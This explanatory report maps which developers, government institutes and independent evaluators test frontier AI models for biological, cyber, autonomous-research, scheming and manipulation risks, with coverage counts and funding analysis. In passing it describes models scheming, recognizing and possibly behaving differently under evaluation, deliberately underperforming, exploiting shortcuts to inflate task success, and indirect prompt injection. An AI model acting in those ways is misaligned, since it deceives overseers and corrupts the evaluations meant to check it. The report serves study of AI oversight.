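# Mapping which organizations test which AI risks

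## Who tests AI models, and what a coverage map records

AI developers, the companies that train and release AI models, test their models for dangerous capabilities and harmful behaviour. Government institutes and independent organizations also run tests, often on the same models. A test, or evaluation, can be a set of questions about laboratory work with pathogens, a hacking exercise, or a long attempt by specialists to bypass a model's safeguards. No public body keeps a full record of who has tested which model for which danger, but research groups have assembled partial maps from the documents that testers chose to publish.

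### Developers, government institutes and independent evaluators

First-party, or internal, tests are those a developer runs on its own models. The developer can inspect everything, from the training data to the weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds. It can also alter the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a survey of outside testing at the turn of 2026, gives OpenAI's risk assessment for the release of gpt-oss as an example. That assessment focused on fine-tuning the model, meaning training it further, to increase certain dangerous capabilities.

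The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, concedes that its members may lack the data or expertise to test for dangers in classified or highly specialized areas. Developers also have products to ship, and Brundage and colleagues point to pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests AI models. It has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and it has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. It has no legal power to demand a model, so it relies on companies to grant access (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September 2026, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed a report that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until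 US authorities had tested them. The institute regained access after 17 days. It doesn't need permission to test open-weight models, because anyone can download them, and it has measured the hacking ability of two Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

METR is an independent, non-profit evaluator with a few dozen staff. One of its specialities is testing whether models can carry out AI research on their own. It has had unusually good access for an independent evaluator. When Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, METR reviewed the evaluation results and descriptions of safeguards behind the report. Most independent evaluators get the same access as a paying customer. Those who do see a model before launch rarely have it for more than a few weeks, and often have it for only a few days.

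Researchers describe these differences as levels of access. In Brundage and colleagues' scheme, a tester with black-box access can send a model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the reasoning it writes out before answering. White-box access includes the full weights and architecture. A separate category, "outside-the-box", covers training data, internal documents, custom fine-tuning and versions of the model that do not refuse harmful requests.

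The level of access matters because a weak result under black-box access is hard to interpret. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), a released model's safeguards can mask its capabilities, and query limits may leave a tester with too few results for sound statistics. The same paper classifies fine-tuning as grey-box access, so authors do not all use these labels in the same way.

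A tester's access can vary from model to model, so it can't be reliably inferred from the kind of organization doing the testing. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines access by what an investigator can obtain rather than by institutional role, because the same party may have different access in different cases. The paper is about investigating incidents, but the same is true of testing. UK AISI can examine the weights of DeepSeek V4-Pro for as long as it likes, while its access to a closed OpenAI model depends on what OpenAI offers.

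*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes third parties from "second-party" contractors, whom the developer hires. Public documents often leave it unclear whether the developer hired an evaluator, so it is more practical to count any outside organization that tests a developer's models as a third-party evaluator. This includes government institutes and other developers. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have each assessed the other's models.

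### System cards and risk domains

Most of what the public knows about these tests comes from system cards, the documents that developers publish with their models to report tests and safeguards. Some developers call them model cards or safety reports. Brundage and colleagues liken them to a company's financial statements, which management prepares and an auditor then checks, but system cards mostly lack such a check.

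The cards also vary in how much detail they give about outside testing. Some name the testers and summarize their findings, while others mention third parties only in general terms. Google DeepMind, for instance, often refers to outside assessment without naming the assessors. An unnamed "external partner" is evidence that someone outside the company tested the model, but two such mentions might refer to the same organization, which makes it hard to count testers. Evaluators sometimes publish the missing details in their own reports, as METR does.

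A risk domain is a class of harm under which testers group their tests, such as biological weapons, cyberattack or manipulation. There is no agreed list. For the audits they propose, Brundage and colleagues use four very broad categories: intentional misuse, unintended behaviour of the system, failures of information security, and harms that emerge from people's dealings with AI, such as emotional dependence. Biological weapons and cyberattack both fall under misuse, so a map using these categories would record a developer's models as tested for misuse after a single test of hacking ability, even if nobody had checked them for help with pathogens. Narrower domains avoid this but leave more entries empty, so two maps of the same tests can give quite different impressions of how complete the testing is.

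### Tested, not tested, unknown

A coverage map is a table recording which organization tested which developer's models for which risk domain. Each cell covers one developer and one domain, and has an entry for every tester: "tested", "not tested" or "unknown". Some maps use individual models instead of developers. The choice matters because a map by developer can show a cell as tested based on a test of a model two generations old.

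An entry of "tested" requires a document that reports the test, and "not tested" also requires evidence, which is scarce because organizations seldom announce the tests they did not run. During the September dispute, the press reported that a named institute would not see named models before US testing, which came close to such evidence. But the companies had not confirmed the report when Kelly wrote, and since access was restored in October, an entry of "not tested" would have needed a date. Where a mapmaker finds no evidence either way, the right entry is "unknown".

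Leaving such cells blank could lead readers to think a risk is untested when the testing may just not be public, as recent American practice shows. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) took on pre-release testing of models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reports that the center's parent, the Commerce Department, later removed its web page about the agreements. By November the center had a new name and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

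Some of the secrecy is deliberate policy. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) reproduces a senator's letter that describes an executive order of 2 June 2026. The order directs three officials, including the director of the National Security Agency, to build a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of advanced models. It lets that director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

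Confidential contracts also hide some tests by private evaluators. The mapping study *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* warns that it covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. The undisclosed tests are probably not a random sample. Secrecy is heaviest around weapons and cyberattacks, where governments have the most reason to test, so a map that assumed no test had been run wherever none was disclosed would tend to understate government testing in those domains. Someone has to run a test to fill an untested cell, but writing to the right office might be enough to resolve an unknown one.

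### Three counts on an invented map

Three simple counts summarize a coverage map.

- **Coverage** is the share of cells with at least one test.
- **External coverage** is the share of cells with at least one third-party test.
- **Repetition** is the average number of testers per covered cell, that is, the total number of testers across all cells divided by the number of cells with at least one test.

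Suppose there are three developers (Alder, Birch and Cedar), one government institute and one independent evaluator. Each cell of the table lists the organizations known to have tested there and those marked "unknown". Any organization not listed in a cell is known not to have tested there.

| Developer | Biological weapons | Cyberattack | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Alder, institute, evaluator | Alder, institute | Alder |
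| Birch | Birch, institute | Birch, institute, evaluator | nobody |
| Cedar | Cedar (institute unknown) | institute (Cedar unknown) | (Cedar unknown) |

Seven of the nine cells have at least one known test, so coverage is 7/9, or 78%. Five have a known third-party test, so external coverage is 5/9, or 56%. Leaving out the government institute would reduce external coverage to 2/9, or 22%, so anyone comparing two maps needs to know whether both count institutes as third parties. The covered cells contain 3, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1 and 1 testers, which add up to 13, so repetition is 13/7, or about 1.9 testers per covered cell.

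These figures count the three unknown entries as untested. If all three were tested, coverage would rise to 8/9 (89%) and external coverage to 6/9 (67%). An accurate summary would give both ends of each range.

A newly discovered test can either raise or lower repetition. If Cedar turns out to have tested its own models for manipulation, and nothing else changes, there are 14 testers over 8 covered cells and repetition falls to 1.75. If Cedar did not run that test but the two other unknown tests took place, there are 15 testers over 7 cells and repetition rises to about 2.1. When much of the map is unknown, low repetition is therefore weak evidence that testers are avoiding cells that others have covered.

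The averages also don't show which risks the testing covers. Every developer in the example has a known test for biological weapons and for cyberattack, but only Alder has one for manipulation. Each tester also counts as one, whether it had the same access as a customer for two days or access to the model's weights for several months.

### What the cells leave open

When a cell lists several testers, their tests may be duplication or replication. A repeated test is duplication if it adds little information to the earlier tests, and replication if it adds information because its method, access or tester is independent. (The Frontier Model Forum uses "replication testing" more narrowly, for re-running a developer's own evaluations to see whether the results hold.) The table doesn't show whether the three biological-weapons tests of Alder's models are duplication or replication. That depends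 on what each tester did.

Empty cells are also ambiguous. Some are gaps, where a test is needed but nobody has run one. Others hide unreported tests, which somebody ran but no public document mentions. Birch's manipulation cell is a gap if its models are capable enough for the test to matter. Cedar's may be a gap or may hide an unreported test, and only Cedar can say which.

### Who would use a map

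People in the field have publicly asked for a map that matches organizations to the ways AI could go wrong and shows which threats have few people working on them. Funders are the obvious users. A foundation with money for one new team might have to choose between another group of cyber specialists and a first group on manipulation, and at present it decides largely from personal knowledge of the field.

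Each time a developer announces a model, institutes and independent evaluators must decide what to test. CAISI cannot test everything on its budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Brundage and colleagues write that assessors now set priorities by factors such as a system's expected risk and how much they would learn from the work. A map would let them also consider whether someone else has already done the test. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) offers nine criteria for deciding who should build the tests. It also recommends brokering between evaluators and companies, which would require the broker to know who already works on what.

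Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must obtain independent external evaluations when they can find qualified assessors. If a developer reports that it found none for a particular harm, a regulator could use a reliable coverage map to check which organizations had recently tested other companies' models for that harm.

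## The AI Safety Index: nine developers and five risk domains

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes, in its appendix, a partial map of which developers test which risks. For the index, seven outside experts graded the safety practices of nine AI companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, France's Mistral, and China's DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

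The institute is a non-profit that also campaigns on AI policy. One indicator in the index is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute set no fixed weights, so the grades also depend on how each expert weighed the evidence. The evidence tables are more useful for mapping than the grades. The institute's staff noted which tests each company reported in the documents for its flagship model, usually with page numbers, so readers can check the entries. They also sent the companies a survey, which five of the nine answered. The index covers evidence up to 3 June 2026.

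### Counting the cells

The tables cover five domains: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, autonomous AI research (whether a model can do the work of the people who build models), scheming and misalignment (whether it deceives its overseers or pursues goals they did not intend), and manipulation of what people believe and do. With nine developers, that makes 45 cells.

In the grid below, a cell counts as tested if the Future of Life Institute describes at least one test that the developer reported as part of assessing the model's risks. If the institute lists the same tests under two domains, both cells count as tested. Where it found nothing, it wrote "Not Mentioned", which the grid shows as "unknown".

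| Developer (model) | Biological and chemical | Cyberattack | AI research | Scheming and misalignment | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7) | tested | tested | tested | tested | tested |
| OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | tested | tested | tested | tested | unknown |
| Google DeepMind (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | tested | tested | tested | tested | tested |
| Meta (Muse Spark) | tested | tested | tested | tested | unknown |
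| xAI (Grok 4.1) | tested | tested | unknown | tested | tested |
| DeepSeek (V4) | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Z.ai (GLM-5) | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Alibaba Cloud (Qwen 3.5 Max) | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Mistral (Mistral Large 3) | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Cells tested | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

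That makes 22 tested cells out of 45, so coverage is at least 49%. Twenty of the 23 unknown cells belong to DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral, none of which reported details of a risk evaluation in any domain. The other three are the manipulation cells for OpenAI and Meta and the AI research cell for xAI.

Several entries could have been coded differently. The only evidence for xAI under manipulation is two tests that the Future of Life Institute classifies as scheming tests: MASK, which measures whether a model lies under pressure, and a test of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. A stricter coder would drop that cell, leaving 21. With looser criteria, Meta's manipulation cell could count too, because Meta tested Muse Spark's skill at social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). The institute labels that test "manipulation" in one table but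 writes "Not Mentioned" in another.

Z.ai has two doubtful cells. For biological risk, the institute credits the company with releasing the same version of GLM-5 that went through its final safety evaluations, but found no details of those evaluations. For cyberattack, Z.ai published a benchmark score that the institute chose not to count. Adding Meta's cell and both of Z.ai's brings the total to 25, so coverage ranges from 47% to 56% depending on the counting rules.

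The grid leaves out tests that outsiders ran on released models without the developer's involvement. Elsewhere in the index, the institute reports models' scores on a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, made up of hazardous virology questions that models should refuse to answer. On a scale where lower is better, DeepSeek's and Mistral's models both scored 100, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.3. Counting that benchmark would fill the biological column for all nine developers, though it measures what a model refuses, not how much it could help an attacker.

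The rows also draw on documents of different ages. xAI's row comes from a November 2025 model card, although the institute scored a newer model, Grok 4.3, on its safety benchmarks. Google DeepMind's row combines the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a longer report on its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro.

### What developers did in each domain

The same entry in the grid can represent very different levels of testing. For biological and chemical risk, Anthropic had nine biologists and two chemists try to get help from Claude Opus 4.7 with weapons scenarios. They found it strong at combining published work but weak at tasks that needed a new approach. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with doctorate holders on questions about laboratory work, including how to fix a faulty protocol. xAI also asked Grok 4.1 about faulty protocols and failed experiments, but it relied largely on existing question sets and used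 only the text questions from two of them.

The companies also drew different kinds of conclusions. OpenAI placed GPT-5.5 in the "High" category of its risk framework, one level below "Critical". Meta judged Muse Spark high-risk without safeguards and moderate or lower with them. xAI assigned no risk level.

None of the five reported an uplift trial on the model in the grid. An uplift trial compares people who have AI help with people who do not, so it shows more directly than any test of the model alone how much AI helps them. Anthropic had run such trials on the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Panoplia Laboratories ran one in a laboratory, comparing novices who could use models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro with novices who had only the internet.

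In cybersecurity, Anthropic, Meta and xAI all used Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96% on Anthropic's selection with one attempt at each challenge. Anthropic acknowledged that the newest models solve nearly all the challenges in tests of this kind, so another Cybench score adds little information. More demanding tests imitate a real attack. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 15 simulated networks and had it look for flaws in widely used, well-protected software. The company rated GPT-5.5 below Critical because the model could not build a complete working attack on such targets by itself. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached its alert threshold for cyberattack, but not the capability level that the alert is meant to anticipate.

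Z.ai's cyber cell depends on what counts as a test of risk. In its technical report on GLM-5, Z.ai reports a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a public benchmark of whether AI can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. The Future of Life Institute noted the score but judged it "not related to risk assessment". Yet Anthropic's cyber cell, which is marked as tested, includes all 1,507 tasks of the same benchmark.

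Anthropic compared its result with those of its earlier models and concluded that Claude Opus 4.7 was about as capable at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, while Z.ai reported its score as a measure of performance and made no judgement about misuse. A reader can't tell from a score alone whether the developer tried to draw out the model's full ability, or what the developer would have done if the score had been higher.

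The distinction is small, though. xAI's cyber cell lists two public benchmarks without a stated risk level, and it counts because xAI presented them in its model card as a check on dangerous capabilities. The institute seems right to exclude Z.ai's score from a map of who assesses risk. But someone deciding which models still need a hacking test would want the score included, since it is evidence of what GLM-5 can do.

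Four companies tested whether their models could do AI research autonomously, using quite different evidence. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 41 real bugs from its own research and 20 problems that had each taken senior staff at least a day. Google DeepMind used five of the seven research tasks in RE-Bench, which each take a person several hours, and omitted the other two because they need internet access. Meta tested software engineering, machine-learning engineering and whole research projects. Anthropic ran similar tasks on Claude Opus 4.7 but based its decision on how fast its models' general capabilities were rising and on a company official's judgement of whether the model could replace research staff. An outsider with access to the models could rerun Google DeepMind's tasks but could not reproduce that judgement. All four companies judged their models to be short of the level that worried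 them.

Tests of scheming measure either a model's ability to scheme or its tendency to do so. Google DeepMind measured ability, with four tests of stealth and eleven of how well the model understands its own situation. xAI's two tests measured tendency. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 redo tasks that its staff had given to coding agents, and found it slightly more misaligned than earlier models, with no evidence of severe cases. Anthropic measured both ability and tendency, and judged the overall risk very low but higher than for its models before Claude Mythos Preview. A low score on ability means only that a model is not yet capable enough to scheme, so it is less reassuring as models improve.

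The manipulation column has the fewest entries, and the three companies in it tested mostly different things. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.7 could run an influence campaign, using one scenario about suppressing votes and one about polarizing a country. It concluded that a person would still have to direct most of the steps. Google DeepMind studied conversations between people and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The largest effect was on changes in belief, with an odds ratio of 3.6 compared with a group that did not use AI, which was below the company's alert threshold. xAI measured flattery and lying. A funder who sees all three companies marked "tested" might wrongly conclude that they checked the same danger.

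### The outside testers

The Future of Life Institute also lists which outside organizations tested each model before release. Four appear more than once: UK AISI; Apollo Research, which specializes in testing for scheming; SecureBio, which works on biological risk; and Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability.

| Developer | Outside testers named | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
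| Anthropic | UK AISI | Cyberattack; misalignment |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Scheming, deception and deliberate underperformance |
| | SecureBio | Biological risk |
| | Irregular, UK AISI | Cyberattack |
| | CAISI | Biological risk; cyberattack |
| | METR | AI research and loss of control, but not directly on GPT-5.5 |
| Google DeepMind | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Four areas, with no breakdown by tester |
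| Meta | Apollo Research | Scheming and loss of control |
| | Irregular | Cyberattack |
| | Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio, Frontier Design | Biological risk, with no breakdown by tester |
| | Scale AI, Handshake AI | Resistance to harmful requests and jailbreaks |
| xAI | none named | |
| Z.ai | none commissioned | |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | no public mention | |

Z.ai said in its survey response that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. Such explicit confirmation is rare. Others may still have tested its models after release, and UK AISI has measured the hacking ability of a later model, GLM-5.2. For xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, the right entry is "unknown".

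The table lists 13 testing organizations in 18 pairings with developers. Apollo Research is listed for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. SecureBio and Irregular are each listed for OpenAI and Meta, and UK AISI for Anthropic and OpenAI. The other nine are listed once each. Assuming Apollo did its usual work for Google DeepMind, the outside evidence on scheming at all three companies depends at least partly on Apollo's methods. Using the same methods makes the models easier to compare, but a blind spot in Apollo's tests could affect the results for all three companies.

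Google DeepMind is the hardest developer to map. The institute names DeepMind's three testers but lists the risks they covered together, without saying who tested which: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. Judging by its other work, Apollo Research probably tested for loss of control, but that is a guess. Meta's four biosecurity partners also share a single entry, which covers work from threat modelling to checking results, so some of them may have advised Meta without testing anything.

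The tables usually show whether an outside test took place, even where the tester is uncertain. Google DeepMind had outside tests in all five domains, OpenAI and Meta in three each, and Anthropic in two. Together these cover 13 of the 45 cells, or 29%. Cyberattack and scheming account for four cells each, biological risk for three, and AI research and manipulation for one each, both at Google DeepMind. Excluding government institutes reduces the total to 11 cells, or 24%, because both of Anthropic's depend on UK AISI.

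The missing details also make it unclear how often testing was repeated. If only one outside organization worked in each of Google DeepMind's domains and only one of Meta's biosecurity partners ran tests, the 22 covered cells contain 38 testers, including the developers themselves, for an average of 1.7 per cell. If every tester worked everywhere it might have, the cells contain 51, for an average of 2.3. Neither count includes METR's work for OpenAI or unnamed testers.

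OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported that the longest continuous access they gave an outside tester before release was between two and three weeks. OpenAI also reported that its outside tests finished after it had deployed the model widely inside the company, while Meta's finished before that point. The developers also control much of what becomes public. OpenAI has the final decision on what its system cards contain, and Google DeepMind published its own high-level summaries of the testers' findings. OpenAI reported that results from some government testing by CAISI and UK AISI are unpublished because the testers prefer that.

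The Future of Life Institute also looked for independent reviews of the developers' own evaluations and found none at any of the nine. Such a review would check whether the company ran its tests as described, whether the tests were good enough to reveal the danger, and whether the results support the company's conclusions. Outside testers run their own tests on a model instead, so the six outside organizations listed for OpenAI in the table don't count as reviewers of its evaluations.

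"None" may be slightly too strong. The institute's entry for Meta includes outside help with the "interpretation and validation of evaluation results", which is close to what the institute was looking for. METR's review of the evidence behind Anthropic's sabotage report was also of this kind, though the institute was asking about Claude Opus 4.7. From 2028, an Illinois law will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but the auditor will check whether the developer followed its own safety framework and related rules.

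### Changes since July 2025

A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute compiled a similar table for seven of the nine developers, all but Alibaba and Mistral. It covered four domains, with no row for manipulation. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had tests in all four. Meta had tests for biological risk and cyberattack, and xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) had none. In total, 14 of the 28 cells (50%) showed tests.

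Across the 28 cells that appear in both years' grids, coverage rose from 14 cells (50%) in 2025 to 19 (68%) in 2026. Overall coverage barely changed, from 50% to 49%, because the 2026 grid adds two developers with no known tests and a fifth domain that few companies cover. The newly covered cells are Meta's for AI research and scheming, and xAI's for biological risk, cyberattack and scheming. No cell lost coverage. DeepSeek and Z.ai had no known tests in either year.

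Meta's reporting changed more than its two new cells show. In 2025, its model card for Llama 4 Maverick covered the most serious risks in about one page and gave no numerical results. The Future of Life Institute still marked biological risk and cyberattack as tested. By 2026, Meta's report on Muse Spark had more than 50 pages on biological and chemical risk, cyberattack and loss of control.

In other cells, the amount of testing or the testers changed, but a map that records only "tested" would not show this because the cells stayed filled. Anthropic's biological tests included an uplift trial for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 but not for Claude Opus 4.7. Apollo Research tested Claude Opus 4 for scheming, but the institute lists only UK AISI for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI's scheming cell for o3 contained only Apollo's tests, but by 2026 OpenAI was also reporting its own. METR tested o3 directly on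 AI research but did not do so for GPT-5.5.

### The system cards of late 2026

Anthropic has released several new models since June. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports tests for biological and chemical risk, cyberattack, AI research and misalignment. METR also tested for AI research, and its findings agreed with Anthropic's view that the model remained well below the company's human researchers. Claude Opus 4.7 had no known outside test in that domain. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A coverage map would mark Anthropic's misalignment cell as "tested" both before and after that change.

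Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later, with tests in all five domains. For manipulation, Anthropic measured how well a version of the model with reduced safety training could plan and run a simulated covert influence operation. This version did better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1. For AI research, the card's executive summary has only the words "External testing" and doesn't name the tester. A reader using only the two summaries would list METR for Claude Mythos 5.1 and an unnamed tester for Claude Opus 5.5, even if METR had tested both.

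OpenAI's entries quickly became outdated. The company had placed GPT-5.5 below its Critical level for cyberattack, but according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, GPT-6 Astra became its first model to reach that level. With the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. For misalignment, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff's work and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also measured how often GPT-6 Astra refused when other AI systems tried to trick it into helping with biological, violent or cyber harm. Like the virology benchmark, this tests safeguards and doesn't show what the model could do without them.

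The opening sections of OpenAI's card name one outside tester, Gray Swan, which measures how well AI systems resist attack. It worked on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page. That test doesn't clearly fit any of the five domains, so a map that used only those domains would leave Gray Swan out. OpenAI also kept editing the card between 9 and 29 September. It corrected health-related results, removed a chart, noted that some alignment tests had changed and added appendices on other products. A map entry based on such a card therefore needs the version date as well as the model name.

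None of these entries applies to OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra, and the June entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't apply to Gemini 4 or to Meta's and xAI's latest models. In a map by model, the risk domains and outside testers for all these newer models are "unknown" until someone fills them in from the new system cards.

### Reading one card

The first step in turning a document into entries is deciding how many models it covers. Anthropic's card released in November covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. A test of the model's capabilities therefore applies to both, while a test of safeguards applies only to the version that has them.

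*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card section by section, following its numbering. It covers biological threats in section 2.2, a METR report on the model's capabilities in 2.3.6 (part of the card's material on AI research), alignment risk in 2.4, cyberattack in section 3 and malicious influence campaigns in 5.1.3. Anthropic's row therefore still has an entry in all five domains, with METR listed as an outside tester for AI research.

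METR has also assessed how far AI is accelerating research and development at Anthropic. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) links to this assessment, which was published four days before the models' release. It covers the company rather than any single model, so a map organized by developer could include it under AI research, but a map organized by model would have no place for it.

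To test for misalignment, Anthropic runs automated audits that put the model in a range of situations, then looks for evaluation awareness, meaning that the model recognizes it is being tested. An investigator reviews each transcript with tools for reading the model's internal activity, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the awareness is connected to something the model chose to do. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The map entry would be "Anthropic, misalignment, tested, November 2026".

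But cheema, writing on the forum LessWrong, objects that the card contains little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the audit makes it look safer than it is. The audit could also make it look more dangerous, because the model might play along with misconduct in a scenario it takes for fiction. cheema also found the wording too confusing to tell how common the awareness is across the audits. Without those details, readers know that Anthropic tested for misalignment but can't tell how far to adjust the result.

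## Who carries out and funds the evaluations cited in 75 system cards

The Safety Index doesn't show how many of the tests outsiders carried out, or who paid for them. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, matches every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organization behind it and to that organization's funders. The paper describes this mapping as preliminary.

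### Internal and external evaluations

The study covers 519 evaluations, about seven per card, and 68% of them were internal. If all the others were external, outsiders carried out about 166 (164 to 168, allowing for rounding), or 2.2 per card, compared with about 4.7 per card for developers. These averages would be the same whether every card cited about two outside evaluations or 25 cards cited six or seven each and the rest cited none. Far fewer than 166 organizations carried out the outside evaluations, since the study describes outside evaluation as a thin layer and finds the same evaluators working for several developers.

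Outsiders seem to play a larger role in the Safety Index, where 13 of the 22 tested cells (59%) had at least one outside test. The two figures are compatible because a single outside test gives a cell external coverage. If a developer runs four biological tests and an outside group runs one, the cell has external coverage even though outsiders ran only 20% of the tests.

Some evaluations are hard to classify as internal or external. OpenAI's biological tests of GPT-5.5 included one it ran with 350 unpublished questions from SecureBio, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anyone mapping these evaluations has to decide whether to count OpenAI or SecureBio as the evaluator, and that decision also determines whose funders to trace.

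Because the count relies on system cards, it also leaves out developers that publish none and gives more weight to those that release many models. Developers choose which results to feature, and Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that somewhat frightening results can benefit developers, because evidence of a dangerous ability is also evidence of a powerful model. The count misses both unpublished government results and internal tests that developers leave out of their cards, so the true internal share could be higher or lower than 68%.

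A count of tests could miss the work of outsiders who review a developer's methods and results without running an evaluation themselves. OpenAI asked outsiders for this kind of review of its gpt-oss fine-tuning because few had the equipment to repeat it. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that their feedback changed the final fine-tuning process.

Each of the 519 evaluations counts once, whatever its size or quality, so the total doesn't reflect differences in test budget or human review. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives examples of how much these can change results. When UK AISI tested models on simulated networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the larger budget.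 METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers threw out successes the model had achieved by exploiting shortcuts.

### Comparing the funding with chance

The study found that a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders recurs across the outside evaluators. Random allocation would also produce some concentration, but the observed concentration was significantly greater.

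Suppose ten funders make 20 grants. One way to measure concentration is to square each funder's share of the grants and add up the squares. This score is 0.10 if every funder makes two grants and 1 if one funder makes all 20. If each grant comes from a funder picked at random, some funders will make four or five grants by chance and others none, so the score will usually be above 0.10. For N grants and k funders, the average score is then 1/N + (1 − 1/N)/k, which here is 0.145.

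If the real grants are less even, with three funders making six, five and four, five more making one each, and two making none, the score is 0.205. Picking funders at random would produce a score at least that high only once or twice in a hundred tries, so luck is a poor explanation for the unevenness.

The meaning of such a result depends on how "chance" is defined. The example gives every funder the same odds, but a foundation with a hundred times as much money as another would normally make more grants. Ruling out equal odds may therefore show only that some funders are richer or more interested than others. A stricter test would keep each funder's number of grants fixed and shuffle the recipients, to see whether the same funders support the same evaluators more often than their number of grants would explain. Neither test would show whether the concentration does any harm.

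Counting grants also ignores their size. The non-profit research group Epoch AI lists its larger donations on its *Funders* page, including $70,000 in March 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026, both from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. A map that gave each grant equal weight would count these two the same, though the second is more than 300 times the first.

### How shared funders could affect what gets tested

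Shared funding could plausibly both cause repeated testing and leave risks untested, but the concentration finding doesn't show that it does either. To show that, researchers would have to link each funder to the risk domains of the tests it supports.

Funders could end up paying for the same tests because they react to the same news. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes them as allocating money according to benchmark scores, market adoption, media sentiment and past incidents. After a widely reported cyberattack, for example, several might each pay for a new team to test hacking ability without knowing what the others had funded.

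A single funder can also support similar projects. Founders Pledge, a charitable funder, backed both FAR.AI and Apart Research to work on manipulation evaluations for the EU's AI Office. Apart received $200,000 for six months of work ahead of the office's August enforcement deadline. Manipulation has the fewest tested cells in the Safety Index, so the money went to a domain that needed it. The two projects may overlap, but a funder that sees both proposals could ask the teams to divide the work and avoid repetition more easily than two funders who don't talk to each other.

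Gaps in testing could arise if a handful of funders support most evaluators and none of them considers a particular risk important. A similar problem exists among the funders of AI projects in poorer countries. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) estimates that $350–600 million a year goes to AI for development, mostly from about a dozen institutions, and identifies none that makes independent evaluation a binding condition of funding. These institutions pay for AI systems rather than for evaluators, but a choice they share can leave many systems without a required test.

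*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites Sunbird and Lelapa, two African AI organizations, as evidence that individual projects can produce high-quality evaluations. But it argues that project funding doesn't sustain the permanent teams and computing power needed to keep testing models as they change.

### What developers pay, and what evaluators accept

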